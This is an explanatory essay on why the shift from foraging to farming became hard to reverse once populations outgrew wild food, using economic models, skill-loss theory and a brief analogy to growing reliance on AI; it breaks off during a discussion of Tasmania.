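# Why farming could not be undone once populations outgrew foraging, and whether reliance on AI could become as hard to reverse

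## The change from foraging to farming and what it means to call it irreversible

For nearly all of their past, humans lived by foraging for wild plants, game and fish. Farming began around the end of the last ice age, between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago in the oldest known case, and people in several parts of the world developed it independently. Today only a few small groups still live mainly from wild food. Some farmers at some times could not go back to foraging, but others could, and which group a people belongs to depends heavily on what "could not" means. Popular histories often leave out this variation and describe the change as a one-way step.

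Foragers ate a wide range of foods. Jared Diamond (1987) reported in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, an essay for *Discover* magazine, that the Bushmen of the Kalahari ate some 75 kinds of wild plant. In one study, during a month when food was plentiful, they took in 2,140 calories and 93 grams of protein a day. By his figures, one Bushman group spent 12 to 19 hours a week getting food, and the Hadza of Tanzania spent 14 or fewer. But these hours leave out all other work, and the figures describe twentieth-century people living on land that farmers did not want. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* that Marshall Sahlins, the anthropologist who popularized the idea that foragers had ample leisure, exaggerated his data.

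Many foraging bands moved camp through the year, and mothers who had to carry their small children spaced births about four years apart. But some foragers settled. In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari recounts that the Natufians, who lived in the Levant from about 12,500 to 9500 BC, built stone houses and granaries and harvested wild cereals from permanent villages. Diamond put the population density of foragers at rarely more than one person per ten square miles, and that of farmers at about a hundred times as much. This difference in density matters more to whether farmers could return to foraging than any difference in diet or leisure.

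Estimates of how many times farming arose independently vary. Lenton and Scheffer (2024), in *Spread of the cycles*, count at least six to ten origins. According to *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, archaeologists have identified at least eleven centres of domestication and proposed several more. The oldest is the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the Levant to what is now Iraq, where people grew wheat, barley, lentils and peas. *Brazilian and Mexican experiences in the study of incipient domestication* dates domesticated squash in the American tropics to about 10,000 years ago, and *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* dates domesticated maize in Mexico to about 9,000 years ago. In northern China, two millets were changing under human influence by 6,500 years ago, according to *Unravelling domestication*. Farming began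 in settings ranging from tropical forest to desert and high mountains, so an explanation that fits one may not fit another.

Cultivation, domestication and agriculture are different things, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Cultivation means planting and tending plants, whether or not the plants have changed genetically. Domestication is genetic change in a plant or animal under human management, and it often leaves the species dependent on people. Agriculture is an economy in which domesticated species supply most of the food. Low-level food production is a mixed economy between foraging and agriculture, in which people grow some crops or keep some animals but still depend largely on wild food.

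Spengler and colleagues insist on the first of these distinctions. People can cultivate a plant for a long time before it evolves any domestication traits, if it ever does. Some plants evolved such traits without anyone meaning to grow them, as rye and oats probably did when they were weeds in other crops. Domestication is also a property of populations. In cereals, the standard evidence is the rachis, the small stem that holds the grain to the ear. It is mostly brittle in wild stands, so the seed falls, and mostly tough in domesticated ones, so the seed stays on for the harvester. Because wild stands also contain a few tough rachises, evidence of domestication requires a high share of them across a whole excavated assemblage.

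These distinctions affect how easily people can go back to foraging. Someone who cultivates a patch of wild barley can stop next year and lose little. A domesticated crop may be unable to survive without its growers, but that doesn't mean they depend on it for food. Reversal becomes a serious question only with agriculture, which by definition supplies most of a population's food.

### Diamond, Harari and Wright on the trap

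Diamond's essay did much to popularise the idea that farming was a mistake. His best evidence came from Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where archaeologists excavated about 800 skeletons from before and after a shift to intensive maize farming around AD 1150. The farmers had nearly 50 per cent more of the enamel defects that indicate childhood malnutrition than their predecessors, and four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia. George Armelagos, who led the work, estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19. Diamond then asked how people "got trapped" by something so bad for them.

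Diamond's answer was that farmers outnumbered foragers and took their land by force. As populations rose at the end of the ice age, some bands chose to grow food and others chose to limit their growth. The farming bands had plenty to eat for a short time, until their populations grew enough to use up the surplus. They then drove off or killed the bands that had kept foraging. This is a reasonable explanation of why foragers lost their land, but it does not explain why a village of unhappy farmers could not return to foraging, a question Diamond did not address. His population density figures could help answer it, but he used them to explain why farmers defeated foragers.

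Harari describes a "luxury trap", a series of small improvements that were each expected to make life easier, such as staying a week longer at a harvest camp, sowing seed deeper, or weeding and watering a field. More food led to more children, who ate the surplus, and the extra work remained. He gives two reasons why people did not then give up farming. The change took so many generations that nobody remembered living differently, and population growth had "burned humanity's boats". If ploughing raised a village from 100 people to 110, he asks, which ten would have volunteered to starve so that the others could go back? He adds, much as Diamond does, that one farming band was enough for farming to take over a region, because its descendants would in time outnumber the foragers around it.

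Harari's question about the ten volunteers is a good one, but it assumes that the village must go back all at once. A village that shrank by half a per cent a year, through fewer births or through people moving away, would get from 110 to 100 in about nineteen years with nobody starving. His figures for the oasis of Jericho are stronger evidence that farming was hard to reverse. He gives it about 100 foragers around 13,000 BC and 1,000 villagers by 8500 BC. At the same rate of decline, returning to 100 would take some 460 years, during which the villagers would have to go on farming and keep their neighbours off the land. His point about memory is weaker because, by his own account, some bands refused to take up farming, so for a time at least farmers still had foragers living within reach.

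Ronald Wright uses "trap" differently. In *Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?* (2019), he defines a progress trap, a term from his 2004 lectures, as "a chain of successes which, upon reaching a certain scale, leads to disaster". In his first example, Stone Age hunters became so skilled that they killed game faster than it could breed, and most of those who survived the shortage became farmers. Farming then led to other traps, including irrigation that built up salt in Sumerian fields.

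Wright's definition concerns where a path ends, not whether people can leave it. They might see a disaster coming and turn back in time, or they might be unable to give up something that never ends in disaster. He comes closest to discussing whether people can leave in an example from his book, quoted in Queen's University's *Biogeochemistry and Global Change* (2008). A village beside a river is a good idea, but when it grows into a city and paves over the good land, "a cure may be impossible", because a city is hard to move. That is an argument about sunk investment, and he does not work out how it applies to the first farmers. The hunting example also has a weakness, since *From Foraging to Farming*, a survey of theories about the change by the economist Jacob Weisdorf (2003), reports that nobody had shown animal extinctions in the right places at the right times to push people into farming.

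All three writers start from the view that farming made most lives worse. Spengler and colleagues think archaeologists of the 1980s and 1990s adopted this view of farming as a Faustian bargain from Romantic ideas about nature, without good evidence. The dispute over harm can stay open here, because a change may be impossible or easy to undo whether it helped people or harmed them.

Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in such traps because people and firms can hand work to AI systems one task at a time, each time for a sensible reason, without anyone deciding that a whole society should depend on them. If similar steps left early farmers unable to return to foraging, their case may help show which forms of reliance on AI people could later undo.

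### What "irreversible" can mean

A person who calls the adoption of farming irreversible may be making any of four claims.

- Going back is impossible at the present population. There is too little wild food for everyone now alive, whatever they are willing to put up with.
- Going back is possible but costly. The people who try it will survive, but they will live worse than if they had stayed.
- Going back is possible only if many act together. A group that gives up its fields alone will lose the land to neighbours who keep theirs, though all of them might manage if all stopped.
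- Going back is possible only slowly. Numbers can fall, woods can regrow and people can relearn skills, but over generations.

The claims have different remedies and require different evidence. Showing that a return to foraging was impossible requires a count of people and an estimate of the wild food available. Showing that it would have left people worse off requires comparing two ways of living, and the people concerned may judge them differently from an archaeologist. Diamond's remark that a hundred malnourished farmers can still outfight one healthy hunter supports the claim about acting together, but it isn't evidence about whether the land could feed the hunter. A change can also be irreversible in one sense and reversible in another. Jericho's thousand villagers could not all have become foragers in a single year, but their descendants might have done so after several centuries of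 decline.

Whether people can return to foraging depends as much on how many of them try. A household can leave a farming village and live in the woods if few others do the same, because wild food that supports a hundred people can usually feed one more family but cannot feed the whole village. A region can return to foraging if enough of its people die or move away. Neither is possible for the species as a whole, which has nowhere else to go and has grown far too large. Weisdorf cites the economist Michael Kremer's estimate that about 4.5 million people were alive worldwide when farming began, compared with some eight billion now.

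The claim that humanity could not go back to foraging is easiest to defend when it means that return was impossible for the species as a whole. Readers tend to apply it to early farming households too, where it is weakest. Lenton and Scheffer note that some farming groups did return to foraging, so the claim cannot be true of every group at every date.

### Ratchets, hysteresis and five mechanisms

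Foraging capacity is the largest population that an area's wild food can support year after year, given people's skills and tools. A ratchet is a process that makes a step easy to take but hard to reverse. Hysteresis, a term from physics, means that a system changes back only after the cause has retreated past the point at which it produced the change.

A couple choosing where to live can illustrate all three. They rent a flat with room for three people, then move to a larger house nearby when its rent drops to 1,500 a month. The extra room lets them have two children. The family of four no longer fits in the flat, so they cannot move back while the children live at home. This is a ratchet, and the flat's limit of three people corresponds to foraging capacity. Now suppose they had no children. If the rent of the house rose slightly above 1,500, they would still stay, because going back would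 mean paying for another move and replacing the furniture they sold. They could still go back, but might not do so until the rent reached 1,900. The gap between 1,500 and 1,900 is hysteresis.

Lenton and Scheffer describe the start of farming in similar terms. As a foraging population grows, each additional forager brings home less, while early planters with plenty of land get roughly the same return from each additional worker. At some population density, a little planting becomes worthwhile alongside foraging. If density then falls, planting is no longer worthwhile and people can drop it, so this first switch is reversible. Once the population exceeds what foraging can support, it can no longer return to foraging alone, which economists such as Weisdorf call the ratchet effect.

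Foraging capacity can change, however, because it depends on people's skills and tools and on the plants and animals in the area. A people that forgets how to forage, or clears its woods, lowers its foraging capacity, and its population may then exceed that capacity without having grown.

Five mechanisms could have prevented a return to foraging. Farming supported more people than wild food could feed, so a general return would have meant hunger. Farmers' children stopped learning where to find wild foods, how to catch game and how to make bitter or poisonous plants safe to eat. Farmers cleared, grazed and drained the woods and wetlands that had supplied wild food. Leaving would also have meant losing their fixed capital, the lasting products of past work such as cleared fields, terraces, orchards and herds. Finally, stored harvests supported a delayed-return economy, in which people work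 now for food they will get, store and hold claims on later. This economy came with rules about property and debt that tied farmers to the next harvest.

Each of these mechanisms is plausible, so they need to be tested against both the dates of events and their order. If planting quickly committed people to farming, archaeologists should find communities that depended on crops soon after the first signs of cultivation. A gap of thousands of years would mean that people could still return to foraging for most of that time. The order matters because a mechanism that appeared after a community already depended on crops cannot have caused that dependence.

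The other is reversion, a return from farming to mainly wild food by people who farmed or whose ancestors farmed. If a group with herds and granaries went back, then having them was not enough to keep it farming. But the groups that went back were probably those with wild land close by and few people to feed, so their success is weak evidence about whether people in a crowded valley with no wild land nearby could have done the same.

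## Population beyond what wild food can feed

Of the five mechanisms, population growth beyond the wild food supply is the easiest to put into numbers. Most of the research comes from economists, who wanted to explain why farming began and had little interest in why it lasted. Weisdorf found that nearly all their theories fit one simple diagram, although they disagree about what set off the change. The diagram shows when people start to farm and, once the amount of food each worker has to produce is added, when they can no longer stop.

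### Where farming begins

The diagram plots the number of workers in an area against the marginal product of labour, which is the extra food that one more worker brings in. While there is empty land to move to, each new forager brings in as much food as the last, so the marginal product of foraging stays constant. The land is full when the number of workers reaches a level Weisdorf labels L0. After that, each newcomer has to forage where others already do and adds less than the one before. Early farmers had more suitable land than they could use, so in the model each new farmer adds the same amount of food, though less than a forager gets on uncrowded land. Lenton and Scheffer note that early farming often did return fewer calories for the work than foraging.

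The rest follows from assuming that people do whatever brings in more food. They all forage until the marginal product of foraging has dropped to that of farming, at a number of workers labelled L2, and from then on any additional worker farms. Suppose a forager on uncrowded land brings in *a*, each worker beyond L0 brings in *b* less than the one before, and a farmer brings in *w*. Then

L2 = L0 + (*a* − *w*) / *b*.

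The population can reach this point by growing. The point can also fall to the population's current size, either because wild food becomes scarcer (*a* falls) or because people get more from their crops (*w* rises). In each case, people usually end up combining farming and foraging. Farming replaces foraging altogether only if it gives a better return even on uncrowded land.

This is Lenton and Scheffer's reversible switch, and better weather can undo it as well as a fall in population. If a run of bad weather ends and the wild cereals recover, the last few farmers do better by foraging and can leave their plots. Weisdorf points out that the result also holds when the returns to farming aren't constant, as long as they fall more slowly than the returns to foraging.

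### A valley with 400 workers

In a hypothetical valley, the first 40 foragers each bring in 10,000 kilocalories of food a day, and each additional forager brings in 100 fewer than the one before. A farmer brings in 6,000, and every worker has to produce 5,000 to feed a household. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Farming starts at 40 + (10 − 6) / 0.1, or 80 workers. The first 40 bring in 400 units by foraging. The other 40 bring in 320, because their yields fall from 10 to 6 and average 8, so the total is 720. If the population grows to 400 workers, 80 keep foraging and 320 farm. The farmers add 1,920 units, or 6 each, for a total of 2,640, or 6.6 per worker.

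Now suppose that all 400 give up farming. The 81st forager adds a little under 6 units, the 100th adds 4, and the 140th adds nothing. The first 40 foragers gather 400 units and the next hundred gather 500, so the most the valley can provide is 900 units, however many people forage. At 5 units each, that supports 180 workers, which is the valley's foraging capacity. The other 220 would have nothing to eat.

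| Workers | Units per worker, foraging and farming | Units per worker, foraging only | If everyone gives up farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9.0 | 9.0 | No loss |
| 120 | 8.0 | 7.3 | They lose 8 per cent of their food |
| 180 | 7.3 | 5.0 | They lose 32 per cent and just survive |
| 400 | 6.6 | 2.25 | There is food for 180 and none for 220 |

A population of between 80 and 180 workers could go back to foraging. People would eat less than they do with farming, but nobody would starve. Even at 180 workers, when 100 of them work in the fields, those 100 could all return to the woods. Beyond 180, the population could not go back without shrinking. In this valley, crops supply half of all food once there are 200 workers, so lock-in comes at about the time the economy becomes agricultural in the strict sense. With other numbers, the two could happen far apart.

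Weisdorf states the ratchet more loosely, writing that population growth makes it impossible to return to less intensive ways of getting food, as if any growth were enough. Lenton and Scheffer are right to separate lock-in from the earlier switch to farming. They call that switch a transcritical bifurcation, a mathematical term for a point at which one stable state replaces another as conditions change. The change reverses at the same point if conditions return. Much of the confusion about whether farming was a one-way step comes from treating the switch and lock-in as one event.

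Crop yield appears in the formula for L2 but does not affect foraging capacity, the number of people who could live on wild food. A better strain of wheat leads people to start farming earlier, perhaps by generations, but it contributes to lock-in only by letting the population grow.

The example also shows how much more is lost when a whole village leaves farming than when one household does. With 400 workers in the valley, one farmer who switches to foraging loses almost nothing, because an extra forager adds about as much as a farmer, roughly 6 units. If ten farmers switch, the valley loses 5 units out of 2,640. If all 320 switch, it loses 1,740. An archaeologist or a traveller could therefore see households going back to wild food year after year in a place where more than half the population would have died if everyone had done so.

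This model has no hysteresis. If the population fell from 400 workers back to 80, people would stop farming at the same population size at which they had started, because the model doesn't include fields they could lose or skills they could forget. The lock-in lasts only as long as the population stays above that size, so it matters how far farming populations grew beyond what wild food could feed and how quickly they could have shrunk back.

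### How far farmers outnumbered foragers

*The Neolithic Revolution from a price-theoretic perspective* (Guzmán and Weisdorf, 2010) reports that population density rose from less than one forager per square mile to 20 or more farmers, and that a typical community grew from about 30 people to 300 or more over a few centuries. The rise in density is at least twentyfold, less than the hundredfold difference Diamond gave, but either would leave far too many people for a return to foraging to be merely difficult. Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimate that agricultural states held three times as many people per area as farming regions without a state.

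A single figure for foragers hides large differences between places. Tallavaara, Eronen and Luoto (2017), in *Productivity, biodiversity, and pathogens influence the global hunter-gatherer population density*, found that forager density depends strongly on how much plant matter grows in a place, how many species live there and how much disease people face. *Sustainable human population density in Western Europe* compares 215 forager groups and gives a rough measure of the effect of plant growth. On its fitted lines, doubling yearly plant growth goes with nearly twice as many people among groups that live mainly by hunting, and about 3.6 times as many among groups that live mainly by gathering. But plant growth accounts for only 28 per cent of the variation among the hunters and 40 per cent among the gatherers. A village of 300 could have been well past capacity in dry hills and comfortably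 below it beside a good river, so archaeologists cannot use a world average to judge whether a particular village had outgrown its wild food.

Recorded densities are also a poor measure of what land could support, because more foragers might have been able to live in a place than actually did. Most recorded groups lived in recent centuries, often on land that farmers had left to them, and nobody recorded foragers in the river valleys where early farmers settled most densely.

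The same weaknesses affect the often-cited figure of about 10 million foragers worldwide just before farming began. Nobody counted them, so such a total has to come from multiplying an assumed density by an area. Over the roughly 130 million square kilometres of land without permanent ice, 10 million people would average one per 13 square kilometres, and Kremer's 4.5 million would average one per 29. Either figure could be badly wrong, and neither is an estimate of the most people that wild food could have fed.

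The error hardly matters for the species as a whole. Even if wild food could feed 100 million people, ten times the usual estimate, that would be one eightieth of the number now alive. But for a particular valley 9,000 years ago, a tenfold error could change the conclusion about whether its people could have returned to foraging.

### How long the way back would take

A population that starts at foraging capacity and grows by 0.1 per cent a year takes about 2,300 years to reach ten times that size. If we assume it then shrinks ten times as fast, by 1 per cent a year, it would return to foraging capacity in about 230 years.

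Like the slower decline imagined for Jericho, this one would not require a famine. Each generation of 25 years would be about 22 per cent smaller than the last if couples raised an average of 1.6 children to adulthood, rather than the two needed to keep numbers level. They would have to keep this up for nine generations and farm throughout, so the generations that decided to leave farming would remain farmers all their lives. In the valley of 400 workers, everyone could live by foraging after about 80 years of this decline, but it would take about 160 years before they ate as well without crops as with them.

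Whether 0.1 per cent a year is a fair growth rate depends on the span of time. By Kremer's figures, which Weisdorf reports, the world's population grew from 4.5 million to 170 million in the eight millennia up to the Roman Empire, or about 0.045 per cent a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes some 5,000 years. But averages over thousands of years can hide much faster growth in one place. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) compare the rates that archaeologists infer from radiocarbon dates with censuses of living foragers. Over long periods, the archaeological rates are near 0.04 per cent a year, whereas the Agta of the Philippines grew by 1.4 per cent, the Hadza by 1.6 and the Aché of Paraguay by 2. Such fast growth cannot have gone on for long, because even at 1 per cent a year a hundred people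 would have become billions in under 2,000 years.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that populations boomed and crashed and that radiocarbon dates are too coarse to show it. They simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew artificial radiocarbon dates from it, and found that the dates reproduced only the average trend. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Finland and Norway, who still lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering in the sixteenth century, show similar swings, with growth of 1 to 3 per cent a year between falls. War caused one collapse in the late 1570s and 1580s. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth and came with complaints of scarce game and hunger.

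If early farmers could also grow at such rates, they might have had only a short time in which they could return to foraging. Growing from 80 workers to 180 takes about 810 years at 0.1 per cent a year and about 80 years at 1 per cent. At the slower rate, thirty generations could have gone back, with some hardship, but at the faster rate the granddaughter of a woman who saw the first field planted might already have been unable to live without farming. Population crashes like those of the Sámi could also have made a return to foraging possible again, by reducing numbers as much in a decade as planned decline does in two centuries.

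### Why farmers' numbers stayed high

So farming populations could have shrunk to a size that wild food could feed without a drastic fall in births. But farmers had no reason to have fewer children for nine generations, and they had several reasons to have more.

Guzmán and Weisdorf build their model on the work children do. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, people did not work until they married, at about 20 for men and between 15 and 20 for women. The children of farmers in the Gambia worked the land from the age of 10. In the model, a tribe of foragers with stable numbers discovers farming, which makes both adults and children more productive. Income rises, and each child takes less of it to raise because children produce part of their own food, so parents have more children. As the population grows, each family's share of the land shrinks and income falls, until births only replace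 deaths again. By then there are more people, and they are poorer than the foragers were. Each child still takes less to raise than a forager's child did, so only a lower income keeps parents from having more.

The model's equations imply that these poor descendants would at first lose by going back to foraging. In the model, a family's income is its productivity multiplied by its working time and divided by the number of people sharing the land. Foraging is less productive than farming, and the population would still be as large on the day of the change, so income would drop below even the farmers' poor level. Deaths would then exceed births, and income would recover as the population shrank to its pre-farming size over the following generations.

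So the model does allow a return to foraging, and the people who complete it are better off than the farmers. But at any given population a family gets more from farming than from foraging, so each generation during the transition would do better for itself by taking up farming again. In the basic version, parents care how many children they have but not how those children fare, so they have no reason to make the sacrifice. This is a better answer to Harari's question than his own, which is that villagers keep farming because going back would mean ten of them starving. In Guzmán and Weisdorf's model nobody needs to starve, but several generations would have to accept being poorer for the benefit of distant descendants.

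In *A theory of preindustrial population dynamics*, the anthropologist James Wood describes a longer series of such steps by combining two ideas that people often treat as rivals. Thomas Malthus held that population grows until food limits it, and the economist Ester Boserup held that crowding drives people to methods that get more food from the same land. Wood connects them through well-being, by which he means the aspects of physical condition that affect survival and reproduction. While methods of producing food stay the same, population grows and well-being falls until births only match deaths. The discomfort this causes gives people a reason to change their methods. A new method raises the limit and improves well-being for a while, until population growth reverses the improvement and pressure builds for the next change.

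Rice farmers who clear a plot, crop it and leave it to rest for years can feed more people if they shorten the rest. As the population grows, their descendants wall off permanent plots, and later generations flood them as paddies. Each change builds on the one before and tends to add less food. By then the population has passed several limits, and the number of people foraging could feed is only the lowest. A paddy-farming district would have too many people even to return to long fallows.

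In Wood's equations, a population below its limit always rises towards it and one above it always falls towards it, so a population can never overshoot and collapse. *Modeling Malthusian Dynamics in Pre-industrial Societies* points this out, and Wood defends it, writing that such crises "are not a necessary feature of Malthusian systems". That may be true in theory, but the Sámi records suggest that real populations did sometimes overshoot, and a model that rules out crashes will make farming look harder to reverse than it was.

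In *Technological Progress, Population Growth, Property Rights, and the Transition to Agriculture* (2005), the economist Matthew Baker tried to measure whether farming societies have a growth process that foragers lack. He built a model in which population and technology affect each other and a society takes up farming when conditions favour it. He then fitted the model to data on 186 pre-modern societies, allowing foragers and farmers to follow different rules. He estimated that technology accounted for roughly 10 per cent of the productivity of farming and had no influence on the productivity of foraging. Among farmers, about 40 per cent of the technology he observed could be due to a feedback loop in which more people produced more inventions, which in turn supported more people. He found no sign of this loop among foragers.

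If Baker is right, each improvement in farming raises the population it can feed, while the number that foraging can feed stays limited by the environment, so the longer people farm, the further they are from being able to stop. Tallavaara and Jørgensen take a different approach but similarly argue that forager numbers cannot grow for long unless the environment becomes more productive.

One reason for caution is that foragers in many places had widened their diets before farming began, adding less favoured but more plentiful foods, which suggests that skill could raise foraging capacity to some extent. Another is that Baker compares different societies and cannot follow a single one as it moves between foraging and farming, so a difference between farmers and foragers in his data may reflect where each lived.

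Lenton and Scheffer take a figure of about 0.25 for the strength of the feedback between population and technology from Baker's later article, *A structural model of the transition to agriculture* (2008). In the usual sense of the term, a feedback gain of 0.25 means that an initial rise of 1 eventually becomes a rise of 1 / (1 − 0.25), or about 1.33. This is well short of runaway growth, which would take a gain of 1 or more. Lenton and Scheffer list other loops that could have added to the effect. Settled parents could have larger families than parents on the move, and people who could store possessions came to want luxury foods. They present these as existing hypotheses, combined in one diagram, and give a number only for the loop between population and technology.

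### When the neighbours farm too

The flat part of Weisdorf's curve, where each additional forager does as well as the last, exists only because people can move away. Archaeologists call this an open donor system, in which a growing population sends its surplus people to empty land and need not start farming as long as it can do so.

Empty land can also undo the lock-in after farming has begun. If two uninhabited valleys with the same wild food as the first lie next to it, the 400 workers can spread out, with about 133 in each valley. If they all forage, they bring in about 6.7 units each, slightly more than the 6.6 they got from mixing foraging and farming in one valley. They could therefore all go back to foraging, even though the wild food in their own valley could feed fewer than half of them.

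If the other two valleys also fill up with farmers until each holds 400 workers, the three valleys will have 1,200 people but still yield at most 2,700 units of wild food, enough for 540. A family that crosses the ridge finds 80 people already foraging there and can add no more wild food than it did at home. The first valley's land and population have not changed, but moving to another valley is no longer a way out for its people.

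In practice the shortfall would be larger, because fields and pasture take up wild land. If they covered half of a valley's hunting and gathering grounds, its foraging capacity would fall from 180 to 90. Lenton and Scheffer argue that the spread of farming reduced the land and wild food left to foragers in this way. They also report that farming spread through Europe mainly because farmers slowly moved into new areas, and less because foragers copied their neighbours. People who gave up farming would therefore have had to forage on land that other farmers were moving into.

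Foragers could close land to one another even without farmers. In *Should I stay or should I go?*, Freeman, Anderies and colleagues (2019) modelled foragers who can use two habitats, one richest in winter and the other in summer, as on the coast of Texas and in the river valleys behind it. Where the seasons differ sharply, moving between the two supports more people than staying in one. But as numbers approach what both habitats can support, a bad year in one sends people into the other and exhausts it too. Foragers in the model then do better by staying in one habitat, and Freeman and colleagues suggest that this leads groups to claim territories. Burials on the Texas coastal plain fit this idea. Cemeteries appear by about 7,000 years ago and multiply from about 3,000 years ago, and bones from the later period show that people ate from either the coast or the river valleys.

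The same article contrasts two groups of recent foragers. In the Kalahari, families moved freely between water holes and shared whatever the camp brought in. Among the Modoc of California, each group had exact boundaries, and crossing them meant war. A farmer who wanted to return to foraging could have joined neighbours like the Kalahari families, but not neighbours like the Modoc. The Modoc are also evidence against a theory, summarised by Weisdorf, from the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas. North and Thomas thought farmers had an advantage because they kept outsiders off their resources, while foragers let anyone in. A critic had already objected that foragers might claim territory too.

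North and Thomas are more convincing when they argue, much as Diamond did, that bands which limited their numbers would lose out to bands that grew. The same risk applies to the 230 years of gentle decline. A community that shrinks by 1 per cent a year while its neighbours hold steady has a tenth of their strength by the end, and the neighbours' younger children need the woods it has left half-empty for its own descendants. All the communities in a region could shrink together if they could agree to it and check on one another for two centuries.

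### If farming began without crowding

One objection to putting so much weight on population is that the evidence has not favored the theory that crowding forced people into farming. If the theory were right, the skeletons of the last foragers in a region should show hunger, but Weisdorf reports that studies have failed to find it just before people domesticated plants. In some places the last foragers were healthier than the first farmers. Farming also seems to have appeared in fairly rich societies with a wide choice of foods. Some researchers think population growth followed farming and did not cause it. If farming began among people whose numbers were steady or even falling, population may seem to have had little to do with it.

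That evidence concerns why farming started, but the ratchet requires population growth only after farming has started. In the valley, 60 foragers can feed themselves without difficulty, since even the last of them brings in 8 units. If someone finds a patch of soil where planted barley yields 8.5, a few people will plant it even without crowding. They can stop the next year, but their descendants will be unable to if there are ever more than 180 of them. Weisdorf built a model in which a population of constant size takes up farming because people accept longer hours in exchange for the goods of potters, priests and other specialists. He admits that it cannot explain why the population then grew so much, and for that he turns to a model by the economist Ola Olsson, in which settled farmers keep having larger families whether or not their yields improve.

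The objection does affect the timing of lock-in. If the first farmers were well below foraging capacity, lock-in cannot have come with the first fields and may have come much later. Falling numbers would have delayed it further. The exception is a population that was falling because its wild food was failing, as may have happened in the Levant when the Younger Dryas, a cold, dry spell, reduced the wild cereals. If every forager's yield in the valley halved, capacity would drop from 180 to 90, and a village of 100 could no longer live by foraging, even though it had not grown. It could return to foraging once the wild foods recovered, provided it had not grown in the meantime.

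Farming for a long time is also weak evidence of lock-in. At 150 workers, the people of the valley get 7.6 units each with crops and would get 6 without them. If their number stayed the same, they might farm for a thousand years because they preferred to eat more, even though they could stop at any time.

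## The loss of foraging knowledge

The estimate that foraging in the valley can feed 180 workers assumes that they all know how to forage. A man who has hoed barley since childhood may bring home less from the woods than one who has always hunted. If so, foraging will feed fewer than 180.

### What a forager has to know

Many wild foods are available only in certain places and for a few weeks, so foragers must know when the nuts ripen on each slope, when the fish run and which water holes outlast a drought. Hunters must be able to tell from a track which animal made it and how long ago. Some plentiful plants are poisonous or too bitter to eat untreated. Acorns need grinding and washing to remove the tannin, and cycad seeds can kill people who do not soak or ferment them first. Foragers also need to know whose land they are on and whom to ask before hunting there, which mattered a great deal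 to the Modoc's neighbours.

Making the equipment takes knowledge too. According to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), a bone-tipped arrow in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials to make. Small mistakes in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers could ruin the arrow.

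The best evidence on how long people take to learn to forage comes from hunting. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) used about 23,000 records from more than 1,800 hunters at 40 sites to estimate how skill changes with age, separately from the effects of labour and equipment. The average hunter's skill peaked at 33, but he already had 89 per cent of his peak skill at 18 and fell below that level only after 56. At 80 he might keep two-thirds of his peak skill. The average age at the peak ranged from about 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia.

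The estimate for teenagers is the weakest part of this curve because, as *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* points out, only 7 per cent of the records came from people under 20. More than three-fifths of all the records came from one people, the Aché. Hunters take longer to master difficult prey. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review of field studies, reports that Aché men are best at finding prey in their late thirties and at hunting monkeys in their forties. Among the Gidra of New Guinea, people aged 35 to 45 were four times as successful as teenagers and young adults, and strength and size did not explain the difference.

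All these hunters grew up among other hunters. An 18-year-old with 89 per cent of his eventual skill has usually spent years following older people around, so the curve does not show how fast an adult farmer could learn to hunt. The Aché evidence suggests the farmer would be at a disadvantage, because men who lacked earlier experience hunted less well.

### How a population loses a skill

A skill can disappear because one generation stops practising it and the next has nobody to learn from. In Henrich's model, a population can also lose a skill that everybody is still trying to learn.

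In the model, each generation copies its most skilled member. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the person whom the next generation copies. The more learners there are, the better the best one is likely to be. If *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert and *β* is how widely the learners' results vary, average skill changes in each generation by

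−*α* + *β* (0.577 + ln *N*).

The first part is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners to choose from. The constant 0.577 comes from the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Henrich uses for the results. Skill holds steady when the two parts cancel out, which happens at a critical number of learners

*N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

For a skill with *α* = 7 and *β* = 1, the critical number of learners is e^6.423, or about 616. A population with 1,000 learners gains about 0.5 units of skill per generation, and one with 300 loses about 0.7. The threshold rises steeply with difficulty, from about 227 learners when *α*/*β* is 6 to about 1,670 when it is 8. A shrinking population should therefore lose its most difficult skills while keeping or even improving the simple ones.

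Henrich's later reply to a critic, *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), gives an example with archers. A grandmaster who scores 150 trains 1,000 beginners, whose typical score afterwards is about 30, with a *β* of 20. By the model's arithmetic, the best of them should score about 180 and can take over as a better teacher. If the class has only ten students, the best should score about 88. If that student then teaches ten others, the best of them should score about 25, and after one more class no skill is left to pass on.

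The relevant population is the people who are in contact with one another and trying to learn the skill, and it can shrink while the total population grows. Suppose 1,000 people in a district learn to make a difficult fish trap, with *α*/*β* at 7. Farming then triples the number of possible learners to 3,000, but only one in six still tries to learn. That leaves 500 learners, too few to maintain the skill at that ratio, so the traps slowly get worse.

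The economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed add that knowledge of a resource does not improve while the resource goes unused. Farmers who stop gathering a wild grain may remember how to harvest it, but they will not find better ways to do it, while their methods for barley improve every year they grow it. Foraging then falls behind farming even if nobody forgets anything. How much farmers lost this way depends on how much foraging would have improved, and Baker's estimates suggest that better technology did little for foragers' productivity.

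### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built his model to explain why the people of Tasmania had so few tools. Their ancestors walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland, 200 kilometres away, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

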